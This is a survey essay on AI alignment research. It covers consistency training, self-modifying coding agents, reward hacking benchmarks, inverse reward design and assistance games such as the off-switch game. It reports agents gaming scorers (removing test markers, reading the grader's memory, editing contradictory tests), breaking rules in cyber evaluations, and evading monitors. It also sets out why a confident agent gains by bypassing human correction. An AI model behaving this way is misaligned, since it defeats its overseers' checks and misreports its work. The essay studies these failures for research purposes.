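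Training a model to agree with itself can strengthen some faults and weaken others. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained open models to show particular faults, then applied seven methods that encourage consistency, including self-refinement and self-rewarding. Reward hacking decreased in 63% of 175 runs. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum, decreased in only 25% of 174 runs and usually grew worse. The increase in sycophancy was strong in a base model but close to zero in versions already trained to follow instructions.

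Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses erratic faults and amplifies stable ones. The reward-hacking outputs varied widely, while the sycophantic ones followed a template of praise and agreement. A control experiment supports part of this account: training on a single answer per question, with no scoring or selection, reduced reward hacking about as much as consistency training did but did not increase sycophancy. If they are right, consistency training would strengthen a settled habit of reading "clean up" as "delete", although none of their tests involved ambiguous requests.

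### Agents that rewrite their memory and code

An agent's behavior can also drift because of what it stores in memory. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from software tasks over three rounds, then asked it to write harmful code. With those strategies in memory, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

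In a second experiment, seven models received records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the feedback on each. If refunds had earned good ratings, for example, a service agent might offer one to a customer who had not asked for it. Across 40 such cases, leading models of the time treated good ratings as the task more than 60% of the time, choosing the action with the best record over the interests of the user or the business.

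*SEABench* (2026) objects that comparing agents before and after they evolve does not show that self-evolution caused the failures, since some may be due to chance or other factors. The second experiment is also limited because the researchers wrote the memories themselves. It shows what such memories can do but not how often agents form them.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an agent that edits its own program. The system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

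Over 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best agent from that run scored 28.9% on a different benchmark, where the original agent scored 14.2%, so the improvement was not limited to SWE-bench.

In a less successful side experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the system to stop its underlying model from faking test results, since the model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a test it had never run. The agent's software recorded a marker whenever a tool really ran, and the scoring program detected faked results by looking for copies of these markers in the model's own text. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by detecting and removing fake results. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers, against its instructions. The scoring program could then no longer find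 faked results, but the model could still produce them.

The agents could not see the scoring program while they modified themselves. Such tricks were more common when agents could see it, so hiding it reduced them but did not stop them all. Later systems choose parent agents differently. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges whole lineages instead of single agents. This may find better parents, but it does not change what the benchmark counts as success.

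### Ten alignment failures with measurable targets

The loop can achieve a lot when people have defined the target well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it on ten language model faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

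The score combined three to five public benchmarks for the same fault. It was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed on each benchmark, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on any one of the benchmarks. Methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were disqualified. The researchers tested the results on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

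On that held-out benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to nearly all of a series of simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and after an average of 6.4 hours the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven.

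Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest score inflates the result because it favours methods that scored well by chance (the optimiser's curse). The held-out results are stronger evidence that the improvements were real.

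Much of the success depended on how people had set up the task. They had chosen the faults, checked the benchmarks and measured each fault in several ways. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. An agent can raise its score on a single benchmark in many ways without fixing the fault, and each additional benchmark rules out some of them.

The agents still looked for shortcuts, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection,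 and that the approach has nothing to optimise when a fault has no benchmark.

### Which errors outside checks can catch

Developers of self-improving agents can reply that their loops also use checks from outside the agent, such as tests, proofs and held-out evaluations, as well as the agent's own judgement. There is good evidence that these checks work.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite itself for eight days. Each version saw one set of scores while working on a task, but the system accepted a rewrite only if it did better on a hidden set. It accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat one that engineers had developed over two years.

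The final agent also engaged in less reward hacking, although nobody had selected for that. The researchers asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then checked whether the programs were still faster when run as part of a larger system. The original agent reward hacked in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32%, and the engineers' version in 39%. This is encouraging, since *SpecBench* (2026), a related paper, had found that 73.8% of such optimisations improved the proxy without a real gain. But the fall from 55% to 32% amounts to only nine of 38 cases, and the researchers could not tell which rewrites produced it.

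Hidden scores catch changes that work only on the examples the agent has seen. Repeated use can weaken this check, because a system that tries many rewrites will eventually accept some that scored well by luck. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) offers a statistical procedure for this problem. In its experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements, while its own method accepted no such changes. The procedure's guarantee covers performance on a given set of tasks under a given score. If both the visible and hidden scores reward freeing disk space, an agent that deletes more reports has improved by that standard.

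Proofs have the same limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. *The New AI* explains that the proofs start from axioms that include the utility function the machine should maximise. A proof could therefore rule out a rewrite that lowers expected utility, but it could not show that the designer had written down the right utility function.

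Tests can catch a misreading if whoever wrote them knew the intended reading. A test that checks whether the reports still exist in an archive folder would fail every deletion, while one that only checks whether the old folder is empty would pass both deletion and archiving. If the agent writes the test itself, it will probably test for its own reading.

People who know what the user wanted can catch misreadings directly, and they may not need to check many cases. If 40% of users wanted archiving, asking ten randomly chosen users would reveal at least one mistaken deletion 99.4% of the time. With the payoffs in the reports example, deletion stops being the better choice once about 9% of users want archiving. At that rate, asking ten users would reveal a mistake 61% of the time, and asking thirty would reveal one 94% of the time.

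These figures depend on the assumption that the person checking will recognise a mistake when they see it. That is reasonable for deleted reports but less so for difficult research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when AI agents work on alignment problems that are hard to supervise, people and agents may miss the same systematic errors. The developers would then be wrongly confident that they had succeeded, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

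## Misspecified rewards: treating the stated goal as evidence

Planning, exploration and self-improvement all increase whatever reward the agent receives, so how much they help the user depends on how closely that reward matches the intended one. Developers rarely write a reward that matches their intentions exactly. An agent could allow for this by treating the reward it receives as evidence about the intended reward rather than as the definition of success.

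### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of intended reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

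A proxy reward is hackable if an agent can switch from one policy to another and raise its proxy reward while lowering its intended reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

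This robot chooses among eight fixed combinations of rooms. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy exists that neither scores every policy the same nor ranks them all exactly as the intended reward does. If the agent can also randomise between actions with any probabilities, every unhackable proxy does one of these two things.

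The old reports show why. Suppose the user wants them deleted, and the proxy is disk space freed.

| Action | Intended reward | Gigabytes freed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 10 |
| Archive in compressed form | 4 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The three actions rank in the same order in both columns. But an agent that deletes with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing averages 6 in each column, which is better than archiving under the intended reward but worse under the proxy. The same conflict arises for every probability of deletion between 0.4 and 0.8. To avoid it, the proxy would have to match the relative sizes of the gaps between the actions' rewards as well as their order.

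The theorem holds even among near-optimal policies. Deleting 98% of the time and otherwise doing nothing earns 9.8 on both the intended reward and the proxy. Deleting 95% of the time and otherwise archiving earns 9.7 on the intended reward and 9.9 on the proxy. The two rewards still rank these policies differently, but the policies' scores differ by only a tenth of a point on each reward.

So the theorem does not imply that optimising a proxy will do harm. An agent that maximises free disk space deletes the reports, which is what this user wants but would harm a user who wanted them archived. The proxy is hackable in both cases. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for a related reason, which is that it counts conflicts no agent would encounter. A reward for washing dishes might give a robot nothing for solving climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes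 is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. They advise assuming that a learned reward is hackable, limiting how far the agent optimises it or which policies it can choose, and validating the resulting policy before deployment.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the intended reward under a reference policy, such as the agent's ordinary behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less intended reward than the reference policy. By this standard, disk space is not hackable for the user who wants deletion, because maximising it gives that user the best possible result.

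### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes her reward literally, it drives through the lava whenever that is the shortest route.

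Their method has the robot infer which intended rewards would have led Alice to write the reward she wrote. The reward for a route ξ is wᵀφ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts features such as squares of grass and w gives each feature a weight. The robot knows Alice's proxy weights w̃ and the environment M̃ she had in mind, but not the intended weights w*. The central assumption is that Alice probably chose a proxy that produces good behaviour in M̃, judged by what she really wants:

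$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here π is the behaviour that the proxy produces in M̃, and β says how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

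The vector φ̃ holds the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in M̃. Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies Alice could have chosen.

Suppose Alice can choose between two proxies. One penalises grass and sends the robot over 8 squares of dirt. The other ignores grass and sends it over 2 squares of dirt and 4 of grass. Alice loses 1 point for each dirt square, and the robot is unsure whether she loses 3 points or 1 for each grass square. If she loses 3, the routes are worth −8 and −14 to her, so with β = 0.5 she picks the first proxy with probability 0.95. If she loses 1, they are worth −8 and −6, and she picks the first with probability 0.27. A robot that starts from even odds and receives the first proxy should therefore put a probability of 0.78 on the larger loss.

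M̃ contains no lava, so the weight on lava affects neither formula. As with exploration, evidence that is equally likely under two goals cannot help the robot tell them apart. The robot therefore becomes more certain about grass but remains as uncertain about lava as it was under its prior.

Averaging over this belief would not save the robot. Say the target is worth 10, the direct route crosses 2 squares of dirt and 2 of lava, and the detour crosses 8 of dirt. If a lava square is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5, the direct route is worth 18 or −2, an average of 8, and the detour is worth 2. The average weight on lava is zero, just as in Alice's literal reward, so the robot drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights {wᵢ} from the posterior and plan for the worst of them:

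$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{i}\, w_i^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The worst case is −2 for the direct route and 2 for the detour, so the robot goes around.

Planning for the worst case requires a reference point. If the robot measured every route relative to the direct one, the direct route would always score 0 and the detour would score either 4 or −16, so the robot would choose the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, and the average features of the training environment worked best. Taking the minimum separately at each step also worked better than taking it over a whole route, probably because no single reward function drawn from the posterior then has to assign a low reward to every type of terrain at once.

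In simulation, the method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. It also handled a form of reward hacking in which two sensors agreed during design but disagreed later. In that case, the robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. The task became much harder when a classifier with only three labels (dirt, grass and target) first labelled each square, because it could label lava as a target.

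These results rest on the strong assumptions that the robot knows which environments the designer had in mind, that the features can express what she wants, and that her mistakes are independent. A real designer may make the same kind of mistake throughout. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones, which the paper acknowledges. In the old reports example, a worst-case planner that still considered both readings possible would never delete anything, even at a 99% probability that the user wanted deletion.

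Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the best use of the posterior would be to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea by having the designer compare candidate reward functions. It also lets the intended reward come from a different, richer set than the set of proxies the designer can write down.

A coding agent could reason about tests in the same way. Suppose a developer asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, but includes a test that passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. If one developer in a thousand really wants 7 excluded, and 2% of the others would write such a test by mistake, the probability that the test reflects the developer's wish is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02), or about 5%. The agent should therefore implement the function as described and tell the developer about the test.

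### Ensembles of reward models

When the proxy is a learned reward model, developers can treat disagreement among several models as a sign of uncertainty about the reward. They train the models on the same human preferences with different random seeds, then use the average score, the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement as the reward. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model should score poorly with the others.

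Ensembles of reward models help only with errors that their members do not share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used ensembles both to train language models and to choose among finished answers. Ensembles outperformed single reward models, and they generalised better when their members were pretrained with different seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. Some reward hacking survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

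A simple model shows how much an ensemble can achieve. Let each member's error be a shared part b plus an independent part with variance σ². The mean squared error of the average of K members is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

With b = σ = 1, this falls from 2 for one model to 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred. Disagreement among the members can be used to estimate σ but not b. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies: as an ensemble grows, the policy it produces converges to the policy for the members' average reward. That is the intended policy unless the members share a bias, in which case it is the policy for the biased reward.

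### Misjudging the task or pursuing the score

Inverse reward design and ensembles both assume that the agent would do what the user wants if it knew what that was. A simple formula separates this assumption from its alternative. Let an agent choose the action a that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_g b(g)\, r(a,g) \;+\; \lambda\, r_{\text{proxy}}(a)$$

where b(g) is its belief over goals and λ is the weight it gives to the score itself. An agent that misjudges the task has λ near 0 and a wrong belief. An agent that disregards the task has an accurate belief and a large λ. If deleting the reports earned 100 points of proxy reward and archiving earned none, an agent certain that the user wanted archiving would still delete them at any λ above 0.375. Better information about the user would change nothing.

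Researchers have looked for the difference by asking models about their behaviour, making the instructions clearer, and changing what models believe about the grader.

#### What models report about their own behaviour

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes clear cases of OpenAI's o3 exploiting the way its tasks were scored. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user intended.

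A model that answers "no" to a direct question can recognise the problem, but it may not have considered the user's intention when it chose the plan. What agents write while they work is better evidence of whether they considered it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents had exploited them. In 59.3% of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid. But most of these agents (42.7% of all runs) presented the shortcut as a successful strategy, which an agent would also do if it thought the shortcut was allowed. In about 17% of the runs, the agent openly questioned the method and submitted the result anyway.

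The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports similarly mixed evidence in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Its cybersecurity tests require models to break into simulated systems within set rules. All five models broke the rules in some runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models described their rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time. AISI suggests that misunderstanding may explain some of these answers, and a task that calls for hacking does make the limits easier to misjudge. In other runs, however, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it.

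#### What clearer instructions change

If agents exploit tests because they misjudge the task, telling them what the user wants should stop them. METR tried this on a task in which o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of 20 runs (results reproduced in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer likely intended, 80% with "Please do not cheat" and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". With 20 runs per prompt, these differences could be due to chance, but an effective instruction would have produced a much larger drop.

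*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the task description. A program that follows the description can't pass, so any agent that passes has broken its instructions. Some tasks are small programming problems and others are repairs to real software projects. The researchers either changed one expected test result or added a test that contradicted an existing one. When one expected result was changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the software repairs but only 2.9% of the small problems.

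| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, small problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task for a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task for a person | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest prompt asked the agent both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest instructions were to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw and not write code just to pass. On small problems, these instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's exploits, so unclear priorities probably caused much of the behaviour there. On software repairs, GPT-5 still exploited more than half the tests despite explicit instructions not to, which is hard to explain as a misreading.

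Without the flag, however, the software returned failed submissions and kept asking for another attempt, even though the instructions said to stop. Some agents may have exploited the tests because they had no other way to finish.

#### What beliefs about the grader change

The most direct test of λ is to change what the model believes about its grader while keeping the user's wishes fixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the second copy's, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

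A late version of o3 from a training run without safety training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version from the same run, the rates were 40% and 24%. The growing gap suggests that this training increased the weight the model gave to the grader's preferences. OpenAI released a different model, so the figures show what reinforcement learning can produce on its own, not how often o3 users would see this behavior.

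*Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behaviour also depends on what it believes about oversight. In one environment, the model had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked, and to undo its changes if it failed. It knew that the automatic check of speed and appearance was switched off. In one run, it twice reversed changes that altered the charts, after noting that they should stay the same. When the honest approach stalled at 224 milliseconds, it reasoned that the instructions did not explicitly require matching output. It then submitted a version that took 143 milliseconds, but only 7.7% of the output matched the original charts.

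This happened in only 2 of 77 runs, but it shows that the two explanations can overlap. The agent interpreted the task correctly at first, then switched to a more convenient interpretation when the correct one became difficult, and its stated belief about the task ended up justifying what it did.

EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) reports on experiments by Sumer Vaid with 20,111 agents. After seeing that a cheating solution had been accepted, 94% of coding agents cheated too. They may have inferred that the user permits such solutions, or merely that the grader accepts them, and the result fits either explanation.

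#### The latest rates

Some newer models exploit their tests far less often. The security company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with OpenAI and Anthropic models having the seven lowest rates. One scenario is much like the old reports. An agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

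The low rates are good news for users whatever the cause, but they do not show which explanation holds for the models that behave well. As Højmark and colleagues point out, when the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's approval acts just like one that pursues the user's goal. It may also recognise a test for reward hacking and choose the answer the testers want.

### Remedies for each explanation

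When agents misjudge the task, the remedies for task uncertainty apply. Instructions can be clearer, and agents can treat tests and rewards as evidence of what the task is and ask when that evidence conflicts. Clearer instructions can make a large difference, as the fall from 92% to 1% on small problems shows.

When agents know the task but pursue the score instead, developers have to change what the score rewards or what the agents can access. Zhong and colleagues cut successful exploits to near zero by hiding the tests from agents, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Monitoring helps less with complex work, as language models that reviewed the agents' records caught 86–89% of exploits on small problems but only 42–65% on software repairs.

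METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches an exploit also rewards exploits that the monitor misses. It suggests instead using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then repairing them. Another approach is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that it does not learn to earn reward by defying its instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy and say that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

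Giving an agent the option to flag a task for a person can help in both cases. An unsure agent can pass the decision on, and an agent that is mainly trying to finish has an acceptable way to do so. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1 than to the OpenAI models. Making the tests read-only worked better for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them.

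## Assistance games: agents that start out unsure of the goal

In inverse reward design, the agent's evidence is a reward that the designer wrote before the agent started work. In an assistance game, the person is present while the agent works, and anything she does, such as moving a file or answering a question, is further evidence of what she wants. She and the agent share one reward function, but only she knows it at the start.

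### Hidden goals

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues studied assistants for tasks such as finding a folder on a computer. In their model, a hidden-goal Markov decision process, the user picks a goal from a known list and then takes turns with the assistant, which sees everything except the goal. The user follows a fixed but not necessarily good policy π_H(a_H | s, θ), the probability that a user with goal θ takes action a_H in state s.

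Fixing the user's policy turns the game into an ordinary partially observable planning problem. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and the user's behaviour becomes part of how the environment responds to the agent's action a_R:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_R, \theta) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$$

Here T is the probability of the next state once both have acted. Each thing the user does also updates the agent's belief over goals:

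$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$$

The reports agent could already learn from an existing "Archive" folder. In an assistance game, it can also learn from what the user does while it works, such as moving one of the reports into that folder herself.

Fern and colleagues prove that hidden-goal problems are PSPACE-complete even when actions never fail, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for solving them. But the proof relies on users whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the end. In a milder version of the problem, the assistant offers a shortcut at each step, and the user ignores it if it doesn't help. An assistant that always offers the shortcut most likely to help right now misses, on average, no more shortcuts than the entropy of the goal distribution in bits. If the goal is one of 1,000 equally likely folders, that limit is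 about ten missed shortcuts.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the user as a second player, who can change her behaviour to inform the agent. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour and assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching, but acting that way is often a poor way to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two of these items, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

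If θ is 0.52, she would make two paperclips if she were alone, worth 1.04. From that, the robot would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. Nobody has to tell her to teach or the robot to learn, since both get the same reward.

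Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a single partially observable problem, in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. This assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their policies before the person learns θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed for exact solutions and drops the requirement that the person be rational.

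### The off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent would let a person switch it off. An agent that is sure of its goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In their game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and let the person allow or stop it.

Suppose the plan is to delete the old reports, ignoring archiving for now. Deleting at once is worth −14 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent proposes deletion to a user who always judges correctly, she allows it in the 60% of cases where she wants it and stops it in the rest. Proposing is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the agent does best by proposing deletion and leaving the off switch alone.

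If the user errs with probability e, she stops some deletions she wants and allows some she doesn't:

$$0.6\,(1-e)\times 10 \;-\; 0.4\,e \times 50 \;=\; 6 - 26e$$

This is above zero only if e is below about 0.23. With a less reliable user, the agent does better to do nothing.

The general incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where U is the plan's value to the person and π_H(U) is the probability that she allows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if she is rational, and is positive if the agent thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad for her. The result depends on the link between her decision and U. A switch that stopped the agent at random half the time would make proposing deletion worth −7, which is worse than doing nothing.

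The incentive disappears as the agent becomes certain. The last column of the table gives the error rate below which proposing is the best option.

| Probability that the user wants deletion | Value of deleting at once | Value of proposing to a perfect judge | Error rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −14 | 6 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.005 |
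| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The limit is highest at a probability of 0.83, where deleting and doing nothing are about equally good. Above that probability the limit falls quickly, and an agent that is certain does best to bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake. Bypassing a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

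People may also err less when more is at stake. The paper models this with π_H(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 10, a user who wants deletion mistakenly stops it 27% of the time, but one who wants the reports kept mistakenly allows it only 0.7% of the time. Proposing is then worth about 4.3. If the user approves everything out of habit, the value falls back to −14.

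If the agent archives whenever the user stops a deletion, proposing the deletion is worth 10 − 27.6e. The agent could also archive without asking, which is worth 6.4, so proposing is better only if e is below 0.13. When the agent has a better safe option, the user has to be more reliable for proposing to be the better choice.

### Russell's case for uncertain agents

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both of these 2016 papers, proposes three principles for AI: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them (summarised in Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*). An agent built this way has its own incentive to ask, learn and accept correction, so its designers don't have to foresee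 every situation in which it should.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compares assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Because raters can be fooled, this training can reward deception. Raters also usually score one reply at a time, which gives the model little reason to ask a question whose benefit comes later. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user wants rather than on her rating. This advantage is clearest in simulation, where the simulator has the user's goal and can compute the reward from it. With real users, a developer still has to measure whether the users got what they wanted, and that measure may be another proxy.

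### AssistanceZero

Earlier researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals in the block-building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Both players earn a point for every correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for every incorrect one. The assistant can't list the possible houses, but real houses have walls, floors and roofs, so it can infer a lot about the rest of the house from what the person has built so far.

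Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. With PPO, the assistant easily learned to build houses it could see, but not to help with hidden ones. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped a little, but they warn that this reward could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from acting.

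AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network has four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of which block belongs at each location, and a prediction of the person's next action. Tree search needs the reward for an action and the state that follows it, but can't observe either in this game, so it estimates them from the last two outputs. The table shows results with a simulated person on houses that were not in the training data.

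| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant | Share of house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – | 70.8% |
| PPO | 203 | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| PPO with both modifications | 191 | 7.2% | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% | 79.8% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's lead doesn't come from extra computation while it plays.

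The simulated person matters as much as the algorithm, because the assistant learns to interpret the behaviour it sees in training. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions of the simulated person. Those that maximised reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Versions that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The best version combined imitation with planning and kept close to the human pace.

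In the human study, Laidlaw and colleagues used an assistant trained with that combined version. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed them. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others like them.

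This is good evidence that an agent can act usefully on a belief over an enormous number of goals. However, the task suits the method because the goal never changes, a wrong block is easy to remove, and each of the person's actions gives some information about the blueprint. The imitator also had few recordings to learn from, and the study did not include full reinforcement learning from human feedback. To extend the method to language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating chat messages as actions, with one model playing a user who has a written task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, but it would learn to interpret simulated users, who may differ from real ones as much as the fast builders did.

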